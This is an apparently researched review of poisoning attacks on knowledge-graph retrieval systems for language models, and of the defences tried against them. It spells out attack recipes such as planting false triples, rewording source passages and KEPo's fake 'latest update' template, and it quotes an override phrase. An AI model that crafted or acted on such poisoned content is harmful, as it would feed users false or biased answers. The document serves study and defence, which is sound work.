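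More plausible forgeries also succeeded more often. Three models never accepted a cleaning function with a suspicious name such as "hack_sanitize_v2". They accepted one with a reasonable name but another warning sign, such as the wrong file extension, in 15–32% of trials. All three always accepted a well-named function that referred to a recognised security standard. In another scenario, the planted entries presented obviously insecure code as an established pattern to copy, and the models accepted it in at most 20% of trials. They could recognise bad code from their training, but their training didn't cover which functions existed in a private codebase.

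How the data reached the model also changed the result for some models. GPT-5.1 rejected the false claim in every trial when the graph's data appeared as text in the user's message, but accepted it in every trial when a tool returned the same data. Zhao and colleagues put retrieved triples into the prompt, so their results might underestimate how readily some models would accept the same triples from a tool.

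It is debatable whether all of this counts as a failure by the models, since they had one source and reported the clear answer it contained. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test people, who might well have trusted the same records.

### Stereotypes as triples

An attacker may also want biased answers rather than factually wrong ones. In *BiasKG*, Luo, Ghawanmeh and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to turn a collection of social stereotypes into 51,371 triples. For each question in BBQ, a test of social bias, their system retrieved the most similar triples and presented them to the model being tested as a "superior source of knowledge and wisdom".

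When models did not have to explain their answers, the share of biased answers rose from 1.6% to 8.9% for GPT-4 and from 7.3% to 13.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. For Mistral-7B, it fell slightly under the same condition, from 48.3% to 46.2%, but rose from 36.3% to 59.7% when the model had to explain its answers. According to the abstract, bias increased in all models, but the results section excludes the Llama-2 models. The share for one of these fell from 63.2% to 43.4% without explanations, partly because the model refused to answer more often.

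The comparison prompt had neither the triples nor the sentence calling them superior. Some of the increase may therefore come from telling the model to defer to the triples, and Luo and colleagues can't separate this from the effect of the triples themselves. Someone who could only edit a graph would not control the sentence calling the triples superior, so the attack fits a situation in which the attacker also writes the prompt.

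### Who can write to the graph

All of these attacks require a way to add facts to the graph. Kumar and Mishra, who reworded questions instead, call this "a strong and often unrealistic capability". How realistic it is depends on the graph. Nobody can add facts to Freebase any more, so the experiments on WebQSP and CWQ use it as a stand-in for graphs that people still edit.

Wikidata is the clearest example of such a graph. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it receives around ten edits per second, or roughly 860,000 a day, which is too many for volunteers to check each one. False facts have reached the public this way. In 2017, after someone changed Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria, iPhones began giving the pop song "Despacito" as the country's national anthem.

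To train a program that detects vandalism, Trokhymovych and colleagues collected about 4.8 million edits people made over two years and checked which ones other editors had reverted. Editors had reverted 11% of insertions, 29% of changes and 35% of removals. The sample includes all the reverted edits that passed the quality filters but only some of those that weren't reverted, so the true rates are lower, though their order should be the same.

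The low rate for insertions may not support Zhao and colleagues' decision to let the attacker only insert, because most insertions are probably honest and that alone would produce a low rate. We would need to know how long false insertions survive, and we can't learn that from a list of reverts, which leaves out the ones nobody noticed. The study found that vandalism in text in other languages lasts more than twice as long as in English text, so an attacker might have more success in those languages.

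The attack might be conspicuous on Wikidata. Giving Chile several new official languages would alter a prominent page and affect every other question about Chile's languages. The random bridges could be even stranger, because the software could record a film or a chemical as someone's nationality. Zhao and colleagues call their attack stealthy because it uses few triples and no new names, but they did not test whether an editor or a detection program would notice it. Many systems also work from a stored copy of Wikidata, so a false edit would reach them only if it survived until someone made the next copy.

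Fewer people can reach a private graph, but weak controls can make it easy for those who do to change it. In the software graph that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied, the agents' tools shared one database login that allowed writing, so anyone with access to the tools could change the graph. The researchers judge from public documentation that several other products may have similar weaknesses, but they did not attack any of them. They also point out that their changes to the graph went through no review and left no record of who made them, unlike most changes to source code.

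### Following a path without checking it

The planted path almost certainly caused RoG's answer to change from Spanish to a list headed by Italian, so RoG does use its graph. The example also shows that RoG looks for chains whose relations suit the question and treats whatever is at the end as a possible answer. Even its original path was only loosely connected to the question, which asked who appointed Bachelet, not what her nationality was.

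The system doesn't check whether the triples in a path are true, and it couldn't do so from the triples alone. (Chile, languages_spoken, Spanish) and (Chile, languages_spoken, Italian) have the same form, and they don't contradict each other because a country can have several languages. To tell which one is false, a system needs other information, such as the model's own knowledge, a second source or a record of who added each fact.

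This is a problem for the idea that a path makes an answer trustworthy. The path from Bachelet through Chile to Italian may be a faithful explanation, since it probably produced the answer. A reader who looked up its two triples would find both in the graph.

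## Editing the text from which a graph is built

An attacker who can't write directly to a GraphRAG system's graph can still add a false triple to it by editing a source document or publishing a new one that the system will collect.

Suppose a town archive contains this text: "Ada Voss opened the Tarn Mill in 1911. She sold it to the Harrow Company in 1920." The language model that builds the graph should extract Voss, the mill and the company as entities, and record that Voss sold the mill to Harrow. An attacker could make either of two one-word changes to this text.

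- Changing "Harrow" to "Barrow" creates a new entity and a false relation. The summary of the community around the mill then reports a sale to the Barrow Company, and the system gives "Barrow" as the buyer.
- Changing "She" to "The owner" adds no false statement. But the model may create a separate entity called "the owner" and attach the sale to it. If someone then asks who bought the mill from Voss, the graph has no link between Voss and the sale.

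The edit takes effect when the system next builds its graph, and then affects every question that draws on the altered part. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) points out that systems often store the summaries in separate, unprotected files, so an intruder could also alter those without changing the documents or triples.

### Using the graph to choose passages

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of edit in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, mainly on Microsoft's GraphRAG. They used GPT-4o-mini to build the graphs and GPT-4o to rewrite the text. Their targeted attack has four steps and is meant to produce a chosen wrong answer to one question.

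1. The attacker picks an entity from the question and scores each community that contains it:

$$V = \frac{(1 + D_e)(1 + C_e)}{\log(1 + \text{length of the summary})}.$$

Here $D_e$ reflects how many links the entity has in that community, and $C_e$ reflects how often it lies on the shortest paths between other entities. A high score means that the entity is central and the summary is short, so a small edit can change much of the summary.

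2. In the highest-scoring community, the attacker takes the entity, its direct neighbours and the links among them, and finds the passages they came from.
3. A weighted sum ranks those passages by the importance of their entities in this small graph (weight 0.5), their similarity to the question (0.3) and their emotional tone (0.2).
4. GPT-4o rewrites the top passages to change facts or tone, and the system rebuilds its graph.

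For each text, GPT-4o wrote 20 to 30 questions that require information from several sections, and people checked the questions. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the system had given the poisoned answer. The table shows success rates in per cent. PoisonedRAG, an attack designed for ordinary text retrieval, adds passages that support the wrong answer and usually begin with the question itself so that the retriever finds them. The last column shows results for a crude attack that inserts emotionally charged words.

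| Text | Targeted attack | PoisonedRAG | Emotional words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1 | 71.5 | 18.2 |
| Wikipedia on the 2007–2008 financial crisis | 89.5 | 68.9 | 14.3 |
| Wikipedia on Japan's asset price bubble | 91.2 | 70.8 | 15.8 |

Rewriting one passage gave 55.8% success, two gave 81.3% and three gave 91.2%. The graph helped in choosing which passages to rewrite, but other signals helped too. Ranking passages only by the importance of their entities gave 65.3%, ranking only by similarity to the question gave 58.2%, and weighting all three signals equally gave 89.8%.

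Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the graph, but the first step of their attack requires knowing its communities and links. An attacker could build a similar graph from the complete text, but most people who edit a Wikipedia page wouldn't have access to all of that text.

The high success rate also doesn't show that the graph affects the answer. The rewritten passages replace the true fact with the false one, so a system that retrieved the same passages as plain text would probably give the wrong answer too.

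### Breaking the links between mentions

The universal attack is more informative about the graph because it is designed to preserve the meaning of each sentence. It targets no particular question and doesn't require access to the graph. For each passage, GPT-4o identifies which words refer to the same person or thing, then writes versions that make those references less clear, for example by replacing a pronoun with a vague noun. The attack selects the version that most changes the entities and relations a model extracts while staying close to the original meaning.

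Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on Microsoft GraphRAG, and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG, a lighter system that searches both a graph and the text. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy only to 85% on both. All these figures are multiples of 5%, which would fit a test of 20 questions. If so, each 45-point drop is a difference of nine answers.

According to Wen and colleagues, the attack changed 60 words in the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War and 32 in *The Little Prince*, less than 0.05% of either text. The true shares are probably higher, because the reported word totals look like counts of characters. They count 94,496 words in *The Little Prince*, but an English translation has only about 17,000. If so, the shares are five or six times larger, though still below 1% for this attack.

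The attack seems to have replaced much of the graph's content rather than just fragmenting it. For the article on the war, 56% of the entities and 28% of the links survived in Microsoft GraphRAG, and 43% and 14% in LightRAG. The explanation given for the damage is that the graph breaks apart because the model no longer recognises that two mentions refer to one entity, so it creates two entities and splits their relations between them. That should increase the number of entities, but the number fell in all four graphs, for instance from 347 to 327 and from 436 to 405.

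Some of this turnover may come from rebuilding the graph rather than from the edits, since a language model can extract different triples from the same text on a second run. Building the graph twice from the unedited text would show how much. Rebuilding alone can't easily explain the lost accuracy, though, because the synonym attack also required a new graph and reduced the number of correct answers by only one or two.

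Accuracy may have fallen because of the damaged graph or because of the edited text itself. In the Microsoft pipeline that Wen and colleagues describe, the model answers from community summaries, so everything it learns from the documents comes through the graph. Damage to the graph should therefore affect its answers. LightRAG can also supply the source passages, where the model could have read the answers if the edits preserved the meaning. Giving the same model the edited passages without a graph would show whether they had become harder to understand. Testing it with neither graph nor passages would also help, since GPT-4o-mini has almost certainly encountered *The Little Prince* in training and may have answered some questions from memory.

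*LogicPoison* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also attacks the connections, by swapping entities of the same type in the text. It targets well-connected entities and those that link the steps of a particular question, and reports large losses in performance. Replacing one person's name with another's usually makes a sentence false, so the method changes the facts as well as the connections, although the paper describes it as attacking the logic without injecting false content.

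### A false fact as the latest development

Most attackers can add a web page more easily than they can edit an existing one, but then the true text stays in the collection and contradicts the false one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, get around this by presenting the false fact as an update. The attacker asks the system the question, notes its answer, and has GPT-4o write a short text in chronological order:

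1. 15 to 25 words of neutral background;
2. 20 to 30 words that accept the system's answer as the earlier view but call it outdated;
3. about 40 words that state the false answer, citing a recent and plausible source.

One question is how doctors diagnose and monitor rectal cancer. The medical guidelines list MRI, colonoscopy and several other tests. The planted text says that researchers began to explore PET scans in the early 2000s, that studies have since found limitations in MRI and colonoscopy, and that a "2024 International Oncology Report" favors PET scans and genetic profiling.

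Chen and colleagues justify the history with conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text $Y$ is, per token, to a language model that has just read $X$:

$$\text{C-PPL}(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}.$$

Let $f$ be the true fact, $f^*$ the false one and $L$ the history that connects them, with $L$ and $f^*$ each about $n$ tokens long. If the history makes the false fact almost certain, the combined text has a perplexity of about $p(L \mid f)^{-1/(2n)}$, compared with $p(f^* \mid f)^{-1/n}$ for the false fact alone. Part of any drop in perplexity comes from averaging over about twice as many tokens. If the false fact alone has a perplexity of 10, adding a history exactly as improbable lowers the perplexity to $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2.

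It is also unclear why perplexity would determine where a fact ends up in the graph, since the GraphRAG version of Edge and colleagues merges entities by name, without checking how surprising a passage is. A simpler explanation for why the history helps is that it mentions the same entities as the true text, so the false triples attach to those entities instead of forming a small, separate community.

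The tests used three sets of questions: Graph-Story, about little-known fiction from before the 20th century; Graph-Medical, about cancer guidelines; and MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. GPT-4o counted an attack as successful only if the output supported the planted answer and didn't contradict it elsewhere. Global search ranks broad summaries or themes, and local search starts from entities close to the question. HippoRAG 2 is another graph-based system. The table gives success rates in per cent.

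| System | KEPo, Story | KEPo, Medical | KEPo, MuSiQue | KEPo, mean | PoisonedRAG, mean | CorruptRAG, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global | 41.6 | 43.3 | 10.3 | 31.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| GraphRAG, local | 70.3 | 63.2 | 83.2 | 72.2 | 40.1 | 54.1 |
| LightRAG, global | 50.7 | 42.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 | 27.2 | 42.3 |
| LightRAG, local | 63.3 | 57.4 | 75.1 | 65.3 | 33.1 | 57.8 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 72.6 | 39.9 | 72.5 | 61.7 | 45.6 | 52.4 |
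| Plain text retrieval | 83.1 | 71.2 | 85.2 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.9 |

CorruptRAG refines PoisonedRAG. PoisonedRAG used five planted texts per question, while the other attacks each used one. A version of KEPo that links several planted texts through invented relations raised the mean on the graph-based systems by only one or two points.

The history accounts for nearly all of KEPo's advantage over PoisonedRAG on LightRAG. When Chen and colleagues removed both parts of the history for the Graph-Story questions, KEPo's success rate fell from 50.7% to 29.3% with global search and from 63.3% to 36.6% with local search, close to PoisonedRAG's 28.8% and 36.8%. The history gave no advantage with plain retrieval, so it probably does more than persuade the model that reads it. But all the attacks scored close to 80% with plain retrieval, which may be near the highest score possible on those questions.

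Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success rates for global search to the small size of the planted text, which makes it unlikely to rank highly among summaries of whole communities. But they tested Nano-GraphRAG, a simplified program that passes on only the top-ranked summaries. The original GraphRAG drafts partial answers from all of them, so the low rates may not apply to it. Ranking also doesn't explain the gap between global and local search in LightRAG. For the medical questions, a planted text was among the top ten results 78.2% of the time with global search and 69.1% with local search, yet global search had the lower success rate, so the loss must occur after retrieval.

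An experiment on British building regulations supports the idea that models accept false updates. In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, Yingyan He added invented notices of 2026 amendments to LightRAG's documents. One raised the minimum width of certain escape stairs from 800 to 900 mm. In three cases with six runs each, every answer repeated the invented value and stated that it had replaced the old one. None counted as a successful attack, because the answers also mentioned the correct value, and the scoring program marked many of them correct. A success rate can therefore miss the kind of error that false updates readily cause.

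### Whether a graph makes poisoning harder

The table shows that attacks designed for plain retrieval succeed clearly less often when the system uses a graph. PoisonedRAG succeeded 79.8% of the time with plain retrieval and between 10.7% and 45.6% with a graph. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, also reports that such attacks are less effective against GraphRAG.

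This is partly because extraction discards much of what makes these attacks work. PoisonedRAG places the question at the start of a passage so that the retriever will match the passage to it, but a question contains no fact to extract. An instruction such as "ignore all previous requirements" also contains no entities or relations. Even if the false fact survives extraction, it may end up in a small community that the system ranks low.

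The size of this protection varies. PoisonedRAG reached about 70% in the GraphRAG tests of Wen and colleagues, compared with the 10.7% and 40.1% that Chen and colleagues measured. Wen and colleagues built each graph from one text, which gave it about a hundred to a few hundred entities, so the planted passages may have made up a larger share of the evidence. The two groups also used different programs and judges.

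The GRAGPoison attack shows how a graph can help an attacker. It looks for a relation that many questions depend on and plants a competing one, along with a story to explain the change and further relations to support it. Its designers reported success rates of up to 98% using less than 68% of the poisoned text that earlier attacks needed, because one false relation can affect many answers. Chen and colleagues had to rebuild the attack from its description and used one text per question. In their tests, its average success rate was between 10.7% and 53.8% on the graph-based systems.

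KEPo weakens the protection a graph gives against poisoning, but its mean success rate was still lower on every graph-based system than with plain retrieval. The evidence that a graph makes poisoning easier is limited to the efficiency of attacks across many questions and a less direct comparison in Yingyan He's thesis.

### Removing the graph or the planted passages

Yingyan He compared a text attack and a graph attack on one LightRAG index, with 150 questions and five planted passages for each. The text attack was modelled on PoisonedRAG. The graph attack adapted GRAGPoison by taking an entity that also occurs elsewhere in the regulations and attaching to it a rival claim about where a rule applies. An attack counted as a strict success only if the attacker's value was present and the correct one was absent. The text attack succeeded on 33 questions and the graph attack on 22.

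This doesn't show which route is more dangerous. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the adapted graph attack left out the claim that the false relation is more recent. According to the thesis, that claim was the most effective part of the cover story in GRAGPoison's own tests.

Two experiments that removed one source of evidence at a time are more useful here. In the first, LightRAG searched only the passages and didn't use its graph. In the second, the graph stayed poisoned, but a filter let through only passages from an approved list of documents. Yingyan He tested the filter as a defence, but it also works as an ablation. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. Some exclude refusals, which were rare.

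| Evidence given to the model | Attack | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Passages only | None | 92 |
| Passages only | Text | 71 |
| Passages and graph | None | 90 |
| Passages and graph | Text | At most 40 |
| Passages and graph | Graph | 42 |
| Approved passages and poisoned graph | Graph | 86 |

The text attack works without a graph, but it did more damage with one. The "at most 40" follows from the thesis's finding that 60% of the answers to those questions lacked the correct value. Yingyan He cautions that the run without the graph can't isolate the graph's effect, partly because each question was asked only once. A gap of about 30 points is too large to come from single asking alone, but the two search modes may also retrieve different passages. A run with the same passages in both conditions would be needed to show whether the graph itself made the attack worse.

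The last two rows use the same attack and the same poisoned graph. Withholding the planted passages raised accuracy from 42% to 86%, so even an attack designed for the graph did most of its damage through the text. Some false claims still reached the prompt. Yingyan He recorded the complete prompt three times for each of two questions, and each time the false claim appeared in the descriptions of entities or relations but not in the passages.

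A test with a genuine document provides stronger evidence that the model uses the graph. Yingyan He added a real 2026 amendment and wrote 20 questions that depend on it. LightRAG answered 3 correctly without the amendment and 16 when it was on the approved list. When the filter withheld the amendment's passages, LightRAG still answered 17 correctly. The approved passages were the same with and without the amendment, so the 14 additional correct answers must have come through the graph. The amendment's wording appeared in the graph's descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where Yingyan He could check. The planted claims may have had less influence through the graph because the approved passages still gave the correct values.

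## Defences and how they have fared

RoG listed Italian among Chile's languages because no step between the graph and the answer checked whether the triple was true. Designers can add such a check to model training, evidence selection, the choice of final answer, or writes to the graph. Some methods they have tried address other problems, such as unhelpful graphs or reworded questions, so those results are weak evidence of how well the methods handle planted facts.

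### Learning when to use the graph

An early idea was to train a model to use its graph only where the graph helps. *SalKG* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea for MHGRN, RN and a third graph encoder. Aaron Chan had also worked on the first perturbation study.

They train one model with the graph and one without it, then compare the probabilities $p$ that the two models give to each answer choice. The usefulness of the graph for that choice is

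$$s = \begin{cases} p_{\text{graph}} - p_{\text{text}} & \text{if the choice is correct,} \\ p_{\text{text}} - p_{\text{graph}} & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

If $s$ is above a small threshold, the graph counts as useful. The correct answer isn't available at test time, so a further network learns to predict this label from the question and the subgraph. Its prediction $\hat{y}$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each model in the final output:

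$$F = \hat{y}\,F_{\text{graph}} + (1-\hat{y})\,F_{\text{text}}.$$

A finer version labels single entities or paths. It removes each one in turn, measures how the model's probabilities change, and marks the ones that helped most. Training then pushes the attention weights towards the marked parts. A hybrid version does both. These are the accuracies on CommonsenseQA with RoBERTa-Large, in per cent:

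| Version | MHGRN | RN |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 69.65 | 69.65 |
| Graph always used | 73.14 | 71.37 |
| SalKG, whole graph | 73.64 | 73.11 |
| SalKG, parts of the graph | 70.00 | 71.64 |
| SalKG, hybrid | 73.37 | 74.13 |
| Parts of the graph, random labels | 73.09 | 69.08 |

The hybrid with RN had the largest gain on this set, at 2.76 points. With MHGRN, the best version gained half a point, which is within the variation between runs.

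With MHGRN, the version that labels the useful entities in the graph did badly, scoring three points lower than the version that labels entities at random. Chan and colleagues suggest that it overfits because it has to use the graph for every question, even when the graph doesn't help. But the version with random labels also has to use the graph for every question, so this can't fully explain the result.

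They also calculated the labels from the correct answers at test time, to see how much a perfect predictor could gain. Accuracy with MHGRN reached 98.63%. This figure is a poor guide to what is achievable, because the formula for $s$ changes sign between correct and wrong choices, so the labels reveal much of the answer.

SalKG improves accuracy on ordinary questions, but it has a gap as a defence. Its labels mark as useful whatever raised the probability of the right answer during training, so a planted triple with a suitable relation would look just as useful as a true one. The text-only model could limit the damage only if the predictor lowered $\hat{y}$ for poisoned subgraphs, and these labels don't train it to do that.

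### A second model and predicted paths

GCR can only write paths that exist in the graph. This stops it from inventing facts but not from using planted ones, because it builds its index of permitted paths from the graph as it stands. If someone has added (Chile, languages_spoken, Italian), the index contains the path from Bachelet through Chile to Italian, and GCR can write that path just as it can write the one to Spanish.

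Under the attack by Zhao and colleagues, GCR lost only 10% of its F1 on WebQSP, compared with 46% for RoG. They suggest that GCR's second model, a general model that picks the final answer, filters out much of the poison. But when they used the same model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to pick RoG's final answers, RoG still lost 36% of its F1, which counts against this explanation.

The difference may arise earlier, when the systems select their paths. Once RoG has chosen the relations nationality and then languages_spoken, its search returns every language they lead to, including the planted ones. GCR's first model has to write entity names as well as relations, so its own knowledge can favour Spanish over Italian before the second model reads anything. Giving both sets of paths to the same final model, and counting the planted answers in each set, would show how much each stage contributes.

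GCR's resistance may also depend on the true answer remaining in the graph. When Dell'Oro replaced the true answers instead of adding wrong ones beside them, GCR gave the altered answer more often than RoG did.

Adding a second model can lower accuracy. After rewording the questions, Kumar and Mishra passed the candidate answers from their graph network to Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model. Among questions with at least one candidate, the network's accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions was 24.19% and Llama's was 9.60%. On WebQSP, the network's was 45.03% and Llama's was 27.61%.

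Their other remedy was to add predicted relation paths to the prompt of RoG's fine-tuned model. This raised its score on the restructured WebQSP questions from 52.83% to 63.51%, a larger gain than the six points on ComplexWebQuestions. A model they fine-tuned on such paths scored 63.76%, so the extra training added only 0.25 points. On the original questions, RoG had scored 80.6% on WebQSP and 56.4% on ComplexWebQuestions. If those scores cover comparable questions, the predicted paths recovered a little over half the loss on ComplexWebQuestions and less than two fifths on WebQSP.

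Kumar and Mishra tested this remedy on reworded questions but not on planted triples, where it could backfire. Nationality followed by languages_spoken is a sensible path for the Bachelet question, but Zhao and colleagues attached their wrong answers to the ends of such paths. A prompt that recommends the path would therefore also direct the model to the planted answer.

### Filters borrowed from text retrieval

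Some defences inspect passages before they reach the model. Wen and colleagues tried three of them against their edits to the source text of a GraphRAG system:

- A perplexity filter flags passages that the language model GPT-2 finds surprising.
- A detector based on a large language model sees a few examples, then labels each passage clean or poisoned.
- A similarity check compares each passage with its original version.

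The table shows precision (the share of flagged passages that contained edits) and recall (the share of edited passages that the filter flagged) as percentages.

| Filter | Targeted attack: precision | Targeted attack: recall | Universal attack: precision | Universal attack: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Language model | 14 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Similarity | – | – | 8 | 6 |

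The first two results are easy to understand. GPT-4o wrote the edits, so the passages were fluent, and a passage that says "Barrow" instead of "Harrow" doesn't look odd when read alone. The similarity check is a strange test because it needs the original text, and anyone who has the original can find every changed word by comparing the two files. The check discards most of that information by reducing the comparison to one similarity score, and it misses 94% of the edited passages.

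Chen and colleagues tried three other defences against KEPo, the attack that presents a false claim as the latest development. One rewords the user's question, one tells the model to ignore any instructions in the retrieved text, and one scans that text for suspicious commands. With GraphRAG's global search, they lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, from 41.6% to between 41.0% and 41.5% on the fiction questions and from 43.3% to between 42.9% and 43.2% on the medical ones. At least 98.6% of the planted tokens remained after each defence.

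These defences suit older attacks and have nothing to detect in KEPo, whose planted text contains no commands and doesn't depend on the exact wording of the question. The result leaves open whether a filter that checked facts could find that text. Wen and colleagues had argued, without testing it, that rewording the question can't help when the graph itself is corrupt, and these figures are consistent with this.

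Labelling sources worked better in one case. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* reports in its review of defences that marking each document with a credibility label cut the success rate of GRAGPoison from 89.2% to 45.7%. The system still retrieved the poisoned documents, and the model often relied on them despite the labels.

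### Checking one planted triple

A system could also examine the triples themselves, before or after retrieval. The triple (Chile, languages_spoken, Italian) shows what the different checks can do.

| Check | Would it catch the triple? |
|---|---|
| Are the entities and the relation new to the graph? | No, all three were already there |
| Does the relation join the right types of thing? | No, Chile is a country and Italian is a language |
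| Does the triple contradict another one? | No, a country can have several languages |
| Does a graph embedding find the triple plausible? | Probably not caught, since Italian resembles the true answers |
| Do several retrieved paths agree? | No, and the vote would favour a wrong answer |
| Does an independent source list the fact? | Probably, if the source covers Chile's languages |
| Did an approved person or source supply it? | Yes, if the attacker is not approved |

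The type check is still useful because it would reject some of the attack's random bridges, such as a film given as someone's nationality, and force the attacker to choose bridges more carefully.

Contradictions are more useful for relations that allow only one value, such as place of birth, but even there they show only that one of two triples is false, not which one. In *Making Theft Useless*, Wang and colleagues plant false triples and describe a film whose retrieved facts include both the true release year, 1997, and a planted one, 2005. In such conflicts, the language model sometimes gave the right value, perhaps from memory. At other times it gave the wrong one, gave both, or answered that it didn't know.

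A plausibility score, such as the distance that TransE calculates, measures how closely a triple resembles others in the graph. Italian and Spanish are both spoken in some countries, so their vectors are likely to be close, and Italian may score well as a language of Chile. A score that rejected Italian might also reject Mapudungun, a true answer for Chile that would be listed for few other countries.

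Voting among paths fails for a different reason. One attacker can add any number of paths, so agreement among paths is evidence only when they come from sources the attacker doesn't control. Of the seven paths that RoG retrieved for the Bachelet question after the attack, two ended at German and one at Spanish, so a simple vote would have chosen German.

Checking a triple against an independent source comes closest to checking the fact itself, but a missing entry doesn't prove the triple false. The answer key for this question includes Puquina, which a shorter list of Chile's languages might omit, so a rule requiring agreement could delete Puquina along with Italian. The source must also be independent of the graph, because a website that copies its facts from the poisoned graph would repeat the false triples.

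### False triples that owners plant themselves

AURA, the program in *Making Theft Useless*, adds false triples to a knowledge graph. These mislead anyone who steals the graph, but authorised users can remove them with a secret key.

Every entity and link carries an encrypted flag, stored under an ordinary name such as "remark". The flag is 0 for true items and 1 for false ones. After each retrieval, the authorised system decrypts the flags and drops everything marked 1 before the language model sees it. The encryption must give a different result each time. Otherwise the flags would take only two values, and a thief could sort the triples without the key.

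With the key, the system's answers matched those from the original graph on every question. Total response time grew by 14% on WebQSP, from 4.20 to 4.79 seconds, and by 3% or less on the other three question sets.

Wang and colleagues then played the thief and tried to find the false triples in the film graph of MetaQA without the key.

| Method | False triples found or removed |
|---|---|
| ODDBALL, which looks for unusual patterns of links | 4.1% |
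| Node2Vec, which looks for entities that don't belong together | 3.3% |
| ODDBALL and Node2Vec combined | 5.5% |
| SEKA, which uses both kinds of feature | 5.5% |
| TransE, trained on the original graph | 19.8% |

After the TransE clean-up, the thief's system still failed on 82.3% of the questions it had answered correctly with the original graph, down from 94.7% before the clean-up. A filter's value also depends on how many true triples it deletes, which these percentages don't measure.

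Unlike a thief, an owner worried about poisoning could often train TransE on the original graph by using an old backup. But comparing the backup directly with the current graph would work better, because it finds every triple added since the backup, true or false, and leaves a much shorter list for people to check.

AURA's success implies that carefully made false triples are very hard to recognise from the graph alone. This is partly by design. AURA takes its false links from the top of a link-prediction model's ranking, so the kind of model used to clean a graph would also score them as plausible. Each invented entity copies all the links of a real one, so its connections look normal.

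When Wang and colleagues planted only invented entities, structural detection caught 20.7% of the false triples. When they planted only false links, the check for meaning caught 28.7%. With both kinds together, the same two methods caught only 4.1% and 3.3%. If each method still caught the same share of each kind, the 4.1% would mean that invented entities account for at most a fifth of the false triples, and the 3.3% would mean that they account for at least 88%. Both can't be true, so mixing the two kinds can't by itself explain the low rates. The detectors must have behaved differently on the mixed graph, so their rates may not carry over to other graphs.

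All these methods are also general-purpose. A thief who knew how AURA works could search for pairs of entities that share nearly all their links, then look up which of the two exists. For films, an encyclopedia or a good language model would settle many cases. Wang and colleagues assume that the thief won't consult experts, because anyone with the experts to check such a graph could have built one. This assumption is reasonable for a graph of unpublished drug research but less so for public facts. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that checks that use only the graph miss most of these triples. Checks against outside knowledge remain largely untested.

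The key succeeds completely where the detectors fail because it reads a record that the owner made when planting the triples, instead of judging the triples themselves. An outside attacker leaves no such record, and AURA's flags would not necessarily keep the attacker's triples out. A flag marks an item as true or false but isn't tied to that item, so an intruder with write access could copy the flag of a true triple onto a new false one. To prevent this, the owner would need a signature calculated from each triple's content with a secret key, because a copied signature would not match the new triple.

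### Controlling what enters the graph

The ordinary form of such a record is provenance, meaning a note of where each fact came from. Yingyan He tested it on LightRAG with the British building regulations, together with two other layers of defence:

1. At retrieval, a filter admits only passages from an approved list of documents. The list stores each file's name, source and hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
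2. In the graph, a program compares relations with a table of values taken in advance from the official text.
3. After generation, a language-inference model checks whether the cited evidence supports each sentence. If the model can't confirm a sentence, the system withholds the answer or gives a cautious reply.

The thesis tested all seven combinations of the three layers. Six met the target, which was to cut the attack's success rate to at most half its original level and to no more than 10%.

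But every combination that included the third layer refused to answer 69% to 80% of the questions under attack, and accuracy without any attack fell by as much as 74 points. In the main experiment, the third layer never found a contradiction between an answer and its evidence, and reported only that it could not confirm the answer. Yingyan He argues that any attack success rate should be reported with the refusal rate and the accuracy on clean data, because a system that answers nothing has an attack success rate of zero.

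The approved-list filter lost less accuracy on clean data. Yingyan He had set a limit of five points for this loss, and the filter met it by only 0.36 points. A variant that handled the graph differently lost 32 points. The filter checks only whether a document is on the list, so it removes true amendments as well as false ones when the document isn't listed.

The defence also does not block attacks through the graph's descriptions of entities and relations, which carry no record of the document they came from. The thesis therefore recommends checking documents before the system builds its graph, and verifying and logging each addition. Someone then has to approve every genuine update, and the system gives the old answer until they do.

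The second layer's table of official values would catch Italian if it covered Chile's languages, but most triples in a graph of millions have no such table. Another protocol in Yingyan He's review resolves conflicts between relations as they enter the graph by comparing their dates and confidence. It wouldn't help in the Chilean case, because the triples don't conflict. Against KEPo, it might favour the planted text, which is presented as newer.

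Simple access restrictions can close some routes entirely. In the software graph that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues poisoned, a read-only login would have blocked changes through the agents' tools. A company that relies on a copy of Wikidata can't choose who edits the original, but it could review changes to the entities it cares about before importing a new copy.

### Attackers who know the defence

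A defence that stops a fixed attack may fail once the attacker adapts to it. Yingyan He's review finds that researchers usually test defences only against a fixed attacker. In one example from the review, a ranking program trained on clean text pushed planted passages down the list of retrieved passages, but an attacker who changed about 1% of the characters regained most of the lost success.

Few tests of this kind exist for systems that use a graph. In one, run by Yingyan He, the attacker wrote the planted documents with the three layers in mind, but these documents worked no better than those in the ordinary attack. This is only limited reassurance, because the approved list removes outside passages whatever they contain, so better wording can't get them through, and the third layer refused most questions anyway.

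An attacker who knew about the list would try to get a document onto it, perhaps by imitating an official amendment or deceiving the person who approves documents. The thesis assumed an attacker who can add documents but can't change the server's settings or the documents already in the index. The hashes would reveal a later change to an approved file, but they wouldn't help if the file was already false when someone approved it.
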